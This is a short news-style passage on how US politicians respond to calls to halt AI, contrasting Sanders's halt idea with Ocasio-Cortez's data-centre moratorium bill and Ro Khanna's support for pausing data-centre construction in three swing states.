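Politicians seem to treat halting AI differently from pausing data-centre construction. When Axios asked about Sanders's idea of halting AI, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said the congresswoman was leading the data-centre moratorium bill in the House and declined to comment on a halt. Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on data-centre construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three of the most closely contested states in presidential elections.
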